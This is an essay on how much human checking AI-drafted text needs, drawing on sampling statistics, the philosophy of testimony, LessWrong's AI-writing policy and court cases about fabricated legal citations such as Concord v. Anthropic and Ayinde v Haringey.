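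The 63% bound assumes that the analyst drew three claims from a large supply. The brief has only 20 claims, so the same reasoning gives a bound of 11 wrong claims, or 55%. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), which is about legal AI, argues that a generated document isn't a sample from anything, so a judgement about one document doesn't carry over to others. That is a good reason not to infer from one clean brief that the next will be clean. The analyst can still sample the claims within a brief, because they can count the claims and choose among them at random.

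Checking a sample of claims cannot reveal an omission, such as the insolvency of the largest maker. In Litvak's test, the seven planted errors that every AI system missed were all omissions.

The 63% is an upper bound on the error rate, not an estimate of it. It depends on the conventional choice of 95% confidence, and at 50% confidence the bound for three clean checks is only 21%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such upper limits in further calculations to be cautious may lead to bad decisions. They recommend combining the checks with whatever else is known.

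The client can do this with the reliable and unreliable drafts of the second calculation. Before any check, the expected rate of plausible errors is 8%. Three clean random checks lower it to 6.4% for the remaining claims, a smaller drop than many readers would expect, and ten lower it to 3.5%. If the sender has corrected four fifths of the blunders, a clean-looking brief that passes three checks has an expected rate of 6.0%, which is still higher than the 5.1% for a clean-looking draft that nobody has edited or checked.

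### Which three claims to check

An analyst in a hurry tends to look up whatever is easiest to find, such as the year the largest maker was founded. A model is also likely to get such well-documented facts right, even when the rest of the brief is unreliable, so confirming the founding year gives the client almost no reason to trust the growth rate.

Suppose ten of the 20 claims are well documented and ten are obscure, and both errors are among the obscure ones. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for the errors left in material that nobody reviewed. If a share e of all claims is wrong, and the analyst checks a share b of the claims and thereby catches a share R of the errors, the error rate among the unchecked claims is

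e × (1 − R) / (1 − b)

Here e is 10% and b is 15%.

| Which three claims the analyst checks | Chance of finding an error | Average error rate among the other 17 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Three well-documented claims | 0% | 11.8% |
| Three random claims | 28% | 10.0% |
| Three obscure claims | 53% | 8.2% |

After the analyst checks three easy claims that were never in doubt, the unchecked claims have a higher error rate than the whole brief had at the start, because they still include both errors. Random checks leave the error rate of the unchecked claims unchanged on average, but they provide evidence about the whole brief because every claim had the same chance of being checked.

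The analyst will find more errors by checking the claims most likely to be wrong, if they can tell which those are. When Lijo's AI reviewer could choose one figure to look up, it caught about twice as many planted errors as a random lookup would have. It was best at catching figures that belonged to another company, which looked odd because they appeared twice in the draft, but plausible errors often don't stand out in this way.

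Disagreement between two automatic checkers can also help reviewers find errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an expert review of 100 AI-generated claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. Of the 89 claims chosen at random, 2 were wrong (2.2%), compared with 3 of the 11 that a second AI model had disputed (27.3%). Eleven claims are too few for an accurate rate, but the gap is large enough to suggest that human reviewers should start with disputed claims.

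A reader needs to know how the sender chose which claims to check. If three obscure or disputed claims turn out to be right, the reader can be more confident than if three random ones do, because a bad brief would probably have got at least one of the harder claims wrong. If the sender says only "I checked three figures", the reader should allow that they may have been the three easiest to check.

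### Errors with a common cause

The bound of 63% assumes that each check is a separate piece of evidence. Suppose the model took five figures from one report. They are likely to be all right or all wrong, depending on whether the report is current. An analyst who checks three of them learns little more than from checking one. In the extreme case, where the three are always right or wrong together, k is 1 and the bound is 95%. It's better to check three claims from different sources.

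One mistake can also appear in several places. Luo and colleagues report that a Codex memo about Home Depot listed comparable sales growth as "not disclosed" in three sections, although the company's earnings release gave it as 0.8%. Looking the figure up correctly for any one of those sections would have exposed the mistake.

Even so, a small spot check would usually miss errors like these, because the memos are long. Codex's memos averaged about 63 claims. If three claims in a memo of that length are wrong, three random checks find at least one of them about 14% of the time. A Codex memo has a 37% chance of containing a contradicted claim before any check, and still about a 34% chance after three clean checks, assuming every faulty memo has three such claims.

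When errors cluster, finding one should lower a reader's confidence more than finding none should raise it. In the earlier example of the reliable and unreliable drafts, suppose one of the analyst's three random checks reveals a plausible error. The probability that the draft is unreliable rises from 50% to 92%, and the analyst should expect about 2.4 more errors among the 17 unchecked claims, compared with 1.1 if all three checked claims had been right. An analyst who corrects only that error and sends the brief has probably left most of the errors in place, and has removed one that could have led the client to doubt the rest.

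## Has a sender who only skimmed endorsed what the text says?

Suppose the client enters the German market because of the cargo-bike brief and learns six months later that growth had been 7%, not 11%. When the client complains, the analyst truthfully answers that a model wrote the figure and that they had only skimmed the page. The client thinks the analyst told them something false, but the analyst thinks they passed on a document that contained a mistake.

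People who have written about such cases give four answers. Some hold that the analyst endorsed every claim by sending the brief. Others think the analyst endorsed only what they checked. A third group says that a model's text can't be anyone's testimony, however carefully the sender checked it, and a fourth thinks the question doesn't matter because only the truth of the text does. They are partly talking about different things, since a person can present a claim as their own, and accept responsibility for it, without checking it against anything.

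### Giving one's word by pressing send

A colleague who walks in with a wet umbrella gives everyone in the room evidence of rain, whether or not they mean to, while one who says "it's raining" also offers their word. Moran's *Getting Told and Being Believed* (2005) argues that a speaker's word is a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. The speaker explicitly assumes responsibility for the truth of what they say, which gives the listener a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this the assurance view of testimony.

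On the assurance view, there is a strong case that the analyst endorsed all 20 claims. Lawlor, another philosopher, quotes Moran as saying that the listener's reason has to come from "something freely undertaken", and nobody forced the analyst to send the brief. The analyst put their name on the page, charged for it and knew the client would rely on it. The client couldn't see how closely the analyst had read, so what the analyst undertook has to depend on what sending a brief normally means between consultant and client. Similarly, a tenant who signs a lease without reading it has generally still agreed to its clause about pets.

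The analyst may not even have noticed the sentence about growth, and it sounds odd to say they told the client something they never had in mind. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman, 2024) quotes a definition by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey that covers this case: a person testifies that something is so if they reasonably intend their words to convey it, or if others reasonably take their words to convey it. The client reasonably took the brief to mean that the market grew by 11%, so by this definition the analyst testified to the 11% growth without thinking about it.

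Speakers have some say in what kind of act they perform. According to Lawlor, Moran gives them authority over whether their words count as, for example, a promise or an assertion. The analyst could have written "here is what ChatGPT gave me" and only passed on a document. But they had to make that clear to the client when they sent the brief. Retracting the figure later ends their commitment only from that day on, so they were still committed to it during the six months when the client was spending money.

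The philosopher Timothy Williamson proposed that one must "assert that p only if one knows that p", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* words it. The way people talk gives this norm some support. They challenge assertions by asking "How do you know?", and a speaker who has no answer usually retreats to "I think so" or "probably". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Assertion* reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker applies the norm to statements that aim to let the hearer know something. Every line of a market brief has that aim. Nickel describes a version of the assurance view that ties the speaker's assurance to such norms. If that version is right, the analyst presented themselves as knowing 20 things.

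The analyst didn't know that growth was 11%, because nobody can know something false. They would have broken Williamson's norm even if they had copied the figure from a misprinted table, though few people would have blamed them. The true claims in the brief are harder to judge. The analyst might say that they know whatever a reliable model writes, just as we know the time from a clock we have never tested. That comparison fits better if the model copied a figure from the trade association's table than if it filled in a likely number. Relying on a likely number is more like assuming that a friend's ticket in a million-ticket lottery has lost, which we don't know until we hear the result, however good the odds are. An analyst who only skimmed can't tell whether the model copied the figure or filled it in.

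The client now has someone to hold responsible, but still has little reason to believe the 11%. On Moran's account, an assurance is enough to offer the listener a reason to believe, though not necessarily a good one. Faulkner (2021), in *The presumption of assurance*, points out that speakers lie and say things they can't back up, and argues that an assurance gives a reason to believe only because listeners trust it. The client's trust is presumably reasonable only if consultants usually check before they give their word. Being answerable will make some of them check. But in the earlier calculation, looking up the claims was worthwhile only for an analyst who would bear more than half of the time lost to a missed error, so an analyst who expects to have to do no more than apologize can accept full responsibility and still skip every lookup.

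So an answerable sender may have verified nothing, and the opposite also happens:

| What happened | Does anyone answer to the client for the growth rate? | Has anyone compared it with a source? |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst looks it up and sends the brief under their own name | Yes | Yes |
| The analyst skims the brief and sends it under their own name | Yes | No |
| A stranger looks it up and posts it anonymously on a forum | No | Yes |
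| The analyst forwards the model's answer, marked "not checked" | Hardly | No |

A client who wants compensation cares about the middle column, while one deciding whether to enter the market cares more about the last column.

### Endorsing only what one checked

The analyst might reply that they never meant to vouch for all 20 claims equally. An analyst who looked up three figures has good grounds for those three claims and weak grounds for the other 17, and it seems more honest to endorse each claim only as strongly as the grounds for it allow. They could endorse only the three, or endorse all 20 with different degrees of confidence.

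*In Defense of Writing With an LLM* describes a still looser relationship between sender and text. Its author lets some of the model's arguments, examples and citations stand because they paint a picture "interesting enough to be worth presenting", and compares this to curation, although museums label paintings to show whose work they are. That may be a fair way to write an essay, since nobody expects a curator to share the painters' opinions. But the client paid for figures, and an interesting picture of the market is no use to them if the growth rate is wrong.

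The brief had no labels, and its sentence about growth was as definite as the sentences the analyst had looked up. A speaker who wants to commit to less has to use weaker words, but the analyst left the model's flat assertions in place. The client can't allow for a limit on the analyst's endorsement that only the analyst knows. A vague statement of the limit helps only a little. If the analyst had checked three figures at random and written "I checked three of these figures" without saying which, the client could have inferred only a 15% chance that the growth rate was one of them.

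Readers sometimes know the limits of what a sender is vouching for without being told. Two colleagues who have agreed to exchange rough drafts both understand that nobody has looked anything up. Writers can also limit what they vouch for by naming a source. "According to the trade association, the market grew by 11%" commits the writer only to the claim that the association reported that figure. But if a model drafted the sentence, it may have supplied the attribution too, and the association may never have reported the figure. An analyst who skims the sentence and sends it is still making an unverified claim about what the association reported.

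Careful authors also decline to promise that everything they write is true. In *The Paradox of the Preface*, Makinson (1965) describes an academic author who follows the custom of thanking colleagues in the preface and taking sole responsibility for any remaining errors. The author believes every statement in the book, or would have left it out, but also believes that at least one is false, because readers found mistakes in all of the author's earlier books. These beliefs can't all be true, yet each seems reasonable. *Beliefs and Probabilities* (2023) notes that philosophers have debated the paradox ever since.

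Suppose an analyst writes a report with 200 claims, looks up every one, and has a 99% chance of being right about each. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 are right is 0.99 to the 200th power, or about 13%. The analyst can reasonably put forward each claim while expecting the report to contain a mistake. Endorsing a document can therefore require having grounds for each claim and correcting those that turn out to be false, but it can't require being sure that the document has no errors.

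The analyst who skimmed can't excuse the 11% by saying that every report contains mistakes. If the client asks how they know the growth rate, the careful analyst can name a table, while the one who skimmed can say only that the model is usually right, and would have to give the same answer for all 20 claims. Makinson's author also accepts responsibility for errors they haven't found, a responsibility the skimming analyst wants to avoid.

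### Words with nobody behind them

TsviBT's *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) denies that a model's text can be the sender's testimony. TsviBT is the username of a writer on LessWrong, a forum mainly about reasoning and AI. The essay argues that readers care most about the thinking behind the words. If two people publish identical texts after thinking quite different things, a reader has reason to respond to them differently. In TsviBT's view, a model's text has no such thinking behind it, so a sender who presents it as somebody's writing is "making me interact with nothing". An earlier comment in *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* says that even reading through the text and nodding along is "not the same" as producing it from one's own understanding.

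TsviBT argues that people informally keep track of who has been right about what, and may trust one friend about mathematics and another about photography. This record is useful only if people stake their reputation on what they say and don't disown it when they turn out to be wrong. In TsviBT's view, saying "that was just something a model wrote" falsifies the record.

A client who has received ten accurate briefs has evidence only that a certain model followed by a skim did well ten times, though the client may conclude that the analyst knows the bicycle trade. That record is little help in predicting whether the next brief will be accurate if the analyst changes models or the market is more obscure. A client who pays for accurate briefs may reasonably not care how the analyst produces them as long as the process stays the same, but the client may not find out when it changes.

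TsviBT also wants to ask the writer questions, such as what a term means, which possibilities they rejected and what they are least sure of. If the client asks whether the 11% refers to unit sales or revenue, an analyst who looked the figure up can go back to the table, but one who only skimmed has to ask the model again and may get a new guess.

Readers also need to trace claims to their origin. In TsviBT's example, David wants to exclude Alice from a group because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, but Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. Similarly, a client who hears 11% from two consultants may count them as two opinions even though both consultants asked the same model.

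According to the essay, a writer's choice of words, order and emphasis also shows how they think about a subject. If the brief opens with the subsidy scheme, the client may infer that the analyst considers the subsidy decisive, when the model just happened to put it first.

TsviBT poses a dilemma for senders who say they checked carefully. If the text contains something surprising that the sender hasn't investigated, they shouldn't post it. If they have investigated it, they could write something better themselves. If nothing is surprising, there is little reason to post it. A commenter replied that making text readable is a separate skill, which not everyone has. TsviBT's argument is more convincing for a forum essay than for a market brief. An analyst who has spent an hour looking up 20 figures may not be able to improve on a tidy page of 20 correct figures, which is exactly what the client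 wants.

The essay is also less absolute than its title. TsviBT accepts that thinking about a text can make it truer, provided the sender would change whatever they found wrong, and adds that "the more you change it, the less my objection applies". Suppose two analysts receive a draft with the correct growth rate of 7%, and neither changes it. One checked it against the trade association's table and would have corrected a wrong rate, while the other skimmed the draft and would have missed it. Their pages are identical, but only the first analyst's check gives the client a reason to believe the 7%. For any claim, a reader can ask whether the sender would have changed it if it had been false. The analyst who skimmed would probably have corrected market shares that added up to 130%, but not an incorrect growth rate of 11%.

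Several replies under *LLM-generated text is not testimony* point out that most real cases are mixed. Uses range from asking a model for a synonym to posting whatever it wrote about seventeenth-century Spain. According to one commenter, most serious users work between these extremes, often going back and forth with the model several times. Another imagines a person who shares a model's summary of a document and writes that they reviewed it closely and think the model did a great job. That note is the person's own testimony, whether or not the summary is. If the analyst had attached such a note to the brief after only skimming it, the note would have been false.

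Long before language models existed, people gave their word in sentences they hadn't written. A minister who reads out a speechwriter's text has told the audience what it says. A press officer who announces that a company's revenue rose by 11% may never have seen the accounts, but the public still takes the announcement as the company's word. One commenter compared sending a model's text to hiring a ghostwriter to expand a rough draft, and suggested that ghostwriting never became a problem because ghostwriters cost so much more than models.

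These comparisons support the client's complaint, because they show that a person or company can be answerable for words somebody else chose. The speechwriter can ask the ministry's economists, though, and the press officer got the figure from a finance department that can explain it. But the growth rate in the brief may come from the trade association or a cycling blog, or it may have no source at all, and the analyst hasn't found out which.

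Mainstream philosophy agrees with TsviBT that the model itself doesn't testify. Freiman finds three assumptions behind this view: machines have no intentions, nobody can judge them as rational and responsible, and people can rely on them but can't trust them as they would a friend, who could betray that trust. Since people do learn things from chatbots, Freiman proposes a separate concept of "AI-testimony". It applies when an AI generates a true statement, an automatic process delivers it with no other human directly involved, and the listener experiences it much as they would a statement from a person.

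The brief seems to fall outside this concept, because the analyst chose to send it. It also differs from a text message that a phone reads aloud, which Freiman counts as the sender's own testimony because the sender thought of the content. Freiman would look for responsibility among the people and institutions behind the technology, and admits that it is hard to divide among them. The developer may share some of the blame for the 11%. But the client dealt with the analyst and relied on the analyst's name, so the analyst may have testified to what the brief says even if the model's output is not itself testimony.

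### Does it matter who stands behind a true sentence?

Whether the German market grew by 7% doesn't depend on who says so. A commenter on TsviBT's essay wrote that most text is about the world, and that how well it matches the world matters much more than whether something like a human mind produced it. Another complained that judging words by the thinking behind them would make personal attacks a good way to argue. Someone else thought the essay should simply have told people not to cite dubious sources, human or model, without checking them. Elizabeth Fricker's view of automated railway announcements gives these critics some support. Freiman reports that she calls the announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that a passenger who discovers that the voice is automated still has good grounds to believe it.

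One reply under *LLM-generated text is not testimony* compares two posts. The first is a 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and anyone can easily check the disproof. The second is a collection of interviews in which Vietnam veterans in nursing homes describe human rights abuses. If a model turns out to have produced both, the number keeps its value but the interviews are worthless.

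As with the number, nobody's experience or sincerity makes the growth rate true, but a client can't check the growth rate nearly as easily. The client can't verify all 20 claims at a glance, so the analyst's word is a large part of their evidence, and its value depends on what the analyst did. Rail passengers are better off, because the railway has connected the announcements to its own information about the trains, and many passengers would notice if the announcements were often wrong.

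Some sentences in a brief are more like the interviews. Suppose the model wrote "In our experience, German dealers pay late." If the analyst has never dealt with a German dealer, that sentence isn't true, even if statistics confirm that they pay late. The client also needs to know whom to ask for a correction, an explanation and perhaps some money back after an error.

### "As much as if I'd written it myself"

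In March 2026, LessWrong's moderators announced new rules for AI-written posts, with stricter enforcement, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. They said that TsviBT's essay had influenced them. They argued that it is enough that the author didn't produce the text, so their reasoning doesn't depend on whether models have minds. A reader who asks why an author is so confident of a claim shouldn't have to hear that the author didn't write that sentence and, on rereading it, isn't so confident.

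The AI researcher Neel Nanda worried that the rules would cover several of Nanda's popular posts. Nanda often dictates a complete rough draft, gives Gemini the recording and samples of past writing, and edits the result. Nanda suggested letting authors declare that they stood by the content "as much as if I'd written it myself", and promised to cut anything the model added that would be false testimony. A moderator replied that this was roughly the right standard, but that they had been "surprised by how bad people are at assessing whether this is actually true". Experienced users misjudged this less often than new ones, but still too often. The moderators did not object to Nanda's posts and considered that amount of AI editing light.

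The moderator gave no figures, and moderators are more likely to notice the authors who judged badly, because a post by someone who judged well may look like any other. Another user in the discussion dictated drafts and had Claude tidy the transcripts. After finishing two-thirds of a long series this way, they reported that the results were hardly worse than their normal writing and that the model hadn't added or dropped any points. Later they reread the drafts, found them almost useless and replaced nearly every sentence. They mostly blamed their own dictation, which had left out too much for readers who didn't already know the ideas. This user had misjudged how clear the text was, not whether they agreed with it.

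The study of physicians who answered patients' messages is stronger evidence that senders can't tell. Fifteen of the 20 missed the signs of ketoacidosis, and most of them would presumably have said they stood by their replies.

The analyst could sincerely make Nanda's declaration about the cargo-bike brief. But if they had written the brief themselves, they would have had to get a growth rate from somewhere, and could probably say where. After a skim, they can promise to take the same blame as an author, but they don't have the knowledge an author would have gained by writing it. Nanda is in a much better position, because the ideas in the dictated draft were Nanda's before the model saw them.

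Narrower questions are harder to answer wrongly. One moderator told Nanda that the result is fine if the author isn't worried about someone asking "Why are you so confident?" about a claim and discovering that the author doesn't endorse it. A commenter proposed asking whether the author can defend each claim without using a model. An analyst who asks this about the growth rate will realize within seconds that they can't defend the figure and haven't verified it, though they still won't know whether it's wrong.

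Another moderator worried less about false statements of opinion than about the implication that every sentence an author includes is interesting and belongs in the conversation. Similarly, a consultant who sends a market brief implies that it contains what the client most needs to know. If all 20 claims were true but the brief left out the largest maker's insolvency, the client would have good reason to complain, even though the consultant had endorsed no false sentence.

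### When sending an unchecked text is wrong

Even if the analyst endorsed the 11%, that doesn't settle whether they acted wrongly. According to de Fine Licht, sending workslop, AI-generated work that only looks adequate, is wrong if it imposes a substantial burden on others that would not otherwise have arisen and that the sender could have prevented without excessive sacrifice. A brief with one wrong figure may not be workslop, but the same considerations apply.

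The burden on the client is substantial, because they planned their entry into a market around the figure. The analyst could have prevented it with an hour of lookups. The same harm might have occurred without AI if the analyst would have copied the 11% from a cycling blog, and de Fine Licht gives less weight to harm that would have happened anyway. The hour the analyst saved is a weak defence. In de Fine Licht's example, a worker saves 30 minutes by sending unreviewed output that takes up an hour of a colleague's time. But even a net saving of time wouldn't automatically justify sending it, because the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit.

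Sending poor AI-generated work can be permissible when the harm is minor, when an overloaded worker can't reasonably avoid it, or when a team has agreed to treat such drafts as starting points. De Fine Licht even argues that it can occasionally be required, if a rough draft is the least harmful way to prevent something serious, such as severe burnout. These exceptions don't cover work that poses serious risks to clients, patients or the public, who typically haven't agreed to receive unchecked work and can't easily bear the harm.

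A sender can also act wrongly without deserving much blame. If the analyst's manager allowed 20 minutes for the brief and punished anyone who complained about deadlines, de Fine Licht would place more of the responsibility on the manager. Reasonable ignorance is another excuse, and the analyst may have been unable to tell that the draft was inadequate.

More controversially, de Fine Licht suggests that people may be less to blame for what a model adds to a vague request, because they endorsed it less consciously. He draws on experiments by Köbis and colleagues in which people reported die rolls through a machine. They were much less honest when they could give the machine a general goal instead of telling it explicitly what to report. De Fine Licht acknowledges that the comparison with a careless sender is only partial, because these people were cheating deliberately. If the excuse were extended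 much further, senders could reduce their blame by reading less. An analyst who could have found the error with a three-minute lookup has a weak claim to this excuse.

An excuse changes what the client should think of the analyst, but it doesn't make the growth rate any more accurate. Neither does an agreement between colleagues to exchange unchecked drafts. The agreement may make it acceptable for the analyst to send the brief to a colleague, who knows that nobody has looked up the figures. But if the colleague forwards it to the client, the client hasn't agreed to this and sees only a finished page with a consultant's name on it.

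## What do courts, lawmakers and forums count as enough checking?

Courts, the European Union and several websites have written rules on how much checking some kinds of AI-generated text need. These rules require up to three things: a person who takes responsibility for the text, a review of it, and verification of its claims. Few written rules specify how much an analyst must check a market brief before a client sees it.

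| Rule | Who answers for the text? | What review does it need? | Which claims must someone verify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts, Rule 11 | Whoever signs the filing | A reasonable inquiry | Not spelled out |
| English courts | The lawyer | A check before use | Legal research done with AI |
| EU AI Act, to publish AI text without a label | A person or company with editorial responsibility | Human review or editorial control | None |
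| LessWrong, from 2025 | The author | At least 1 minute per 50 words | All information |
| LessWrong, since March 2026 | The author, outside labelled blocks | None specified | None specified |
| Wikipedia, to avoid fast deletion | Nobody in particular | Enough to remove obvious traces of a chatbot | None |

If the cargo-bike brief followed one of these rules, what the client could infer about the 11% growth rate would depend on which rule.

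### What a signature certifies

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs an American court filing certifies that its legal arguments rest on existing law, or on a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them. The signer certifies this to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears corporate disputes, has a rule with the same wording. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), one of its judges called the signature "a certification to the tribunal" and not a mere formality.

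The rule doesn't set a number of citations that a lawyer has to open. Its drafters explained in 1983 that a reasonable inquiry depends on such things as how much time the signer had and whether they had to rely on a client for the facts. The standard therefore takes into account how hard something is to check. A case citation is easy to check because free databases hold most published American decisions, and anyone can open one in a minute or two. A lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist can hardly claim to have made a reasonable inquiry. It would be harder to decide what counts as a reasonable inquiry for a growth rate that a trade association sells only to its members. *Amending Rule 11 for the Generative AI Era* (2026), a law review article, proposes that the rule spell out what a reasonable inquiry into AI output involves.

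American judges have applied the standard to AI since 2023, when a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about such material. It held 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people without a lawyer (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). A British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

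The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth quarter. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools, and thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. The latest figure may still rise as more decisions come to light. The database includes only errors that a court noticed and wrote about. If models now invent fewer cases but still misdescribe real ones, courts will notice a smaller share of the errors, and the count will fall faster than the number of errors.

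### Signatures without a check

The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi had already noticed that shift. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Elrod (2026) writes that the problem is now often false quotations attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than fake cases. The brief in *Fletcher* had 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. One sentence described an earlier decision as reversing a penalty that it had affirmed. The court asked the lawyer how she had verified the brief, got no description of any steps, and concluded that she had taken none. It fined her $2,500 and said it would probably have imposed a lesser sanction if she had been more forthcoming.

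Two years earlier, the same court had considered requiring everyone who filed a document to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI's text for accuracy. Many of the 13 public comments objected that existing rules already required accurate filings, and the court dropped the proposal.

A judge would have learned little from such a certificate, because someone who hasn't checked can still sign it. In a Delaware case that Morris James (2025) summarises, a man representing himself admitted using AI and insisted that he had confirmed all his citations, but some of the authorities were invented and others were real cases that didn't support his points. People can also sincerely believe that a check took place when it didn't. Outside lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that nonexistent authorities had appeared in eight filings. According to Brinsa's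 *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the lawyer who used the AI tool believed that it was connected to the firm's legal database and checked citations itself.

A second signature doesn't necessarily mean that a second person checked the text. Bar and Bench reports that five lawyers in a Kansas patent case signed filings with defective citations, and that in February 2026 the judge held that all five had violated Rule 11. Fines ranged from $1,000 to $5,000, though one of the five avoided sanctions, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief*. A judge seeing five names on the brief might have assumed that several people had read the cited cases. The nurses who were supposed to double-check medicines independently, and almost never did, gave the same false impression.

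Opponents in a lawsuit have a strong reason to look for errors, but they don't always report all of them. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found eight places where a motion misquoted authorities, cited ones that didn't support its argument, or cited ones from the wrong jurisdiction. The judge delayed an order on sanctions to see what the opponent would file. The opponent's reply pointed out one nonexistent quotation.

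In *Leiske*, a large Delaware firm filed a brief containing fabricated quotations even though it had the recommended safeguards. Its policy required an experienced lawyer to check whatever an AI tool produced, and it had trained over 200 people in AI ethics. Brinsa writes in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* that Richard Rollo, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, used an AI search tool to draft and condense arguments, left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. The other side found the fabricated quotations.

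Rollo filed a corrected brief the next day that removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases in place. For example, it still cited one decision for a principle about the financial interests of company directors and other fiduciaries, although that decision concerned the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and never mentioned the principle. Nobody had read the decisions the first time, and correcting the descriptions would have required reading them, but whoever revised the brief evidently treated the errors as mistakes in punctuation.

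In November the judge fined Rollo $2,500 and spared the firm because of its policy and training. That may divide the blame fairly, but a client can infer from such a policy only that somebody was supposed to review the brief.

The fines are probably too small to make lawyers check. Looking up the 21 faulty passages in *Fletcher* at three minutes each would have taken about an hour. For a lawyer who charges $400 an hour, a $2,500 fine makes that hour worthwhile only if the chance of being fined is above 16%. Some judges don't fine at all. Choe-Groves (2026), a federal judge sitting in Delaware, only warned a lawyer who had filed AI errors without proper review. Public embarrassment is presumably a stronger deterrent, since the legal press reports these decisions, which name the lawyers.

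### Which parts of a filing the rules cover

Some American courts have replaced the reasonable inquiry with more specific demands. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a new state rule that requires filings to verify that the authorities they name "exist and are accurately cited". A judge who trusts a lawyer to comply can expect the cited cases to exist. The rule does not cover the facts of the dispute, which models also invent. In a murder appeal in New Mexico, ChatGPT made up police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. Checking every citation in that filing would not have exposed the invented testimony, which had to be compared with the trial record.

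The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *Standing Order 26-01* covers such errors by making litigants responsible for verifying everything that an AI tool drafted or helped to draft, including quotations, paraphrases, legal analysis and the factual background. Under this standard, the analyst would need a source for both the 11% and the sentence that interprets it. But even the Kansas order applies only to what the filing contains. It doesn't require litigants to check whether the AI left out a case that hurts the client's argument, which would be like leaving out the bike maker's insolvency.

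The leading English decision is the High Court's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister had cited five cases that didn't exist. In the other, a solicitor had relied on legal research that the client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. Official law reports and the National Archives' database of judgments count as authoritative.

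The duty applies equally to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, as the solicitor did. The court compared them to a lawyer who relies on a trainee's work. Under a similar rule for consultants, an analyst who received the brief from a colleague and forwarded it to the client could not use the excuse that it was the colleague who used the model.

*Ayinde* is clearer than Rule 11 about what counts as a check. The lawyer must consult an authoritative source, so rereading the text or asking the chatbot whether its cases are real is not enough. A reader who knows that an English lawyer complied can infer that someone compared the legal research with such a source. The court decided against contempt proceedings in both cases, but it said that law firm partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take "practical and effective measures" to make sure everyone understands these duties.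 New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025) reports that courts will ask about those measures in future hearings.

### A citation check that missed the title

Most of these lawyers either had not checked anything or could not show that they had. In *Concord v. Anthropic* the lawyers said under oath that they had checked a citation by hand, and explained how.

In 2025, music publishers suing Anthropic over song lyrics disagreed with the company about how many records of conversations with Claude it should hand over as a sample. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, argued in a written declaration for a margin of error of 25%, while the publishers wanted 5%. With the other values both sides accepted, the standard formula gives about 1 million records for a 25% margin and about 26 million for 5%.

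Chen's declaration cited an article in the journal *The American Statistician*. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's attorney from Latham* (2025) reproduces the footnote, which gave the title as "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data". No such article exists, and its supposed authors had never worked together. The footnote linked to a real article about confidence intervals for rare events, written by two other people.

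Dukanovic (2025), one of Anthropic's lawyers, explains in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* how this happened. A colleague had found the real article with a Google search, and Dukanovic gave Claude the link and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. To check the citation, the legal team opened the link, read the article, confirmed that it supported Chen's claim and corrected the volume and page numbers. They didn't notice that the article's title and authors differed from those in the footnote. They also missed a wrong title in another footnote and an extra word in a company's name.

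In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Dukanovic Declaration Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), the publishers objected to the phrase "an honest citation mistake" because nobody disputed that Claude had invented the details. The judge's order in *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) called the error "a plain and simple AI hallucination", but less grave than it had first appeared, because the article existed and a person had found it. The judge was more troubled by the check, and wrote that it was unclear how a person checking citations could have missed a completely different title.

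The team may have missed the false title because they were checking whether the article supported Chen, which meant reading the article, not its title. The false title sounded like a real article on the subject, so nothing in the footnote looked odd. The beginners who edited audio descriptions also left subtle errors in place, even with the film playing beside the text. Or the team's check may have been less thorough than the declaration suggests, since its author was defending her own team's work.

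If the declaration is accurate, the lawyers did the harder part of the job by verifying the claim that mattered. The error didn't weaken the substance of Chen's argument, because the real article recommends margins between 10% and 50%. The judge still struck the paragraph of Chen's declaration that relied on the footnote and said the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration. She settled on a margin of about 11.3%, or 5 million records. A judge who finds an invented title can't see the work that went into the rest, so she has to allow for the possibility that the rest is no better.

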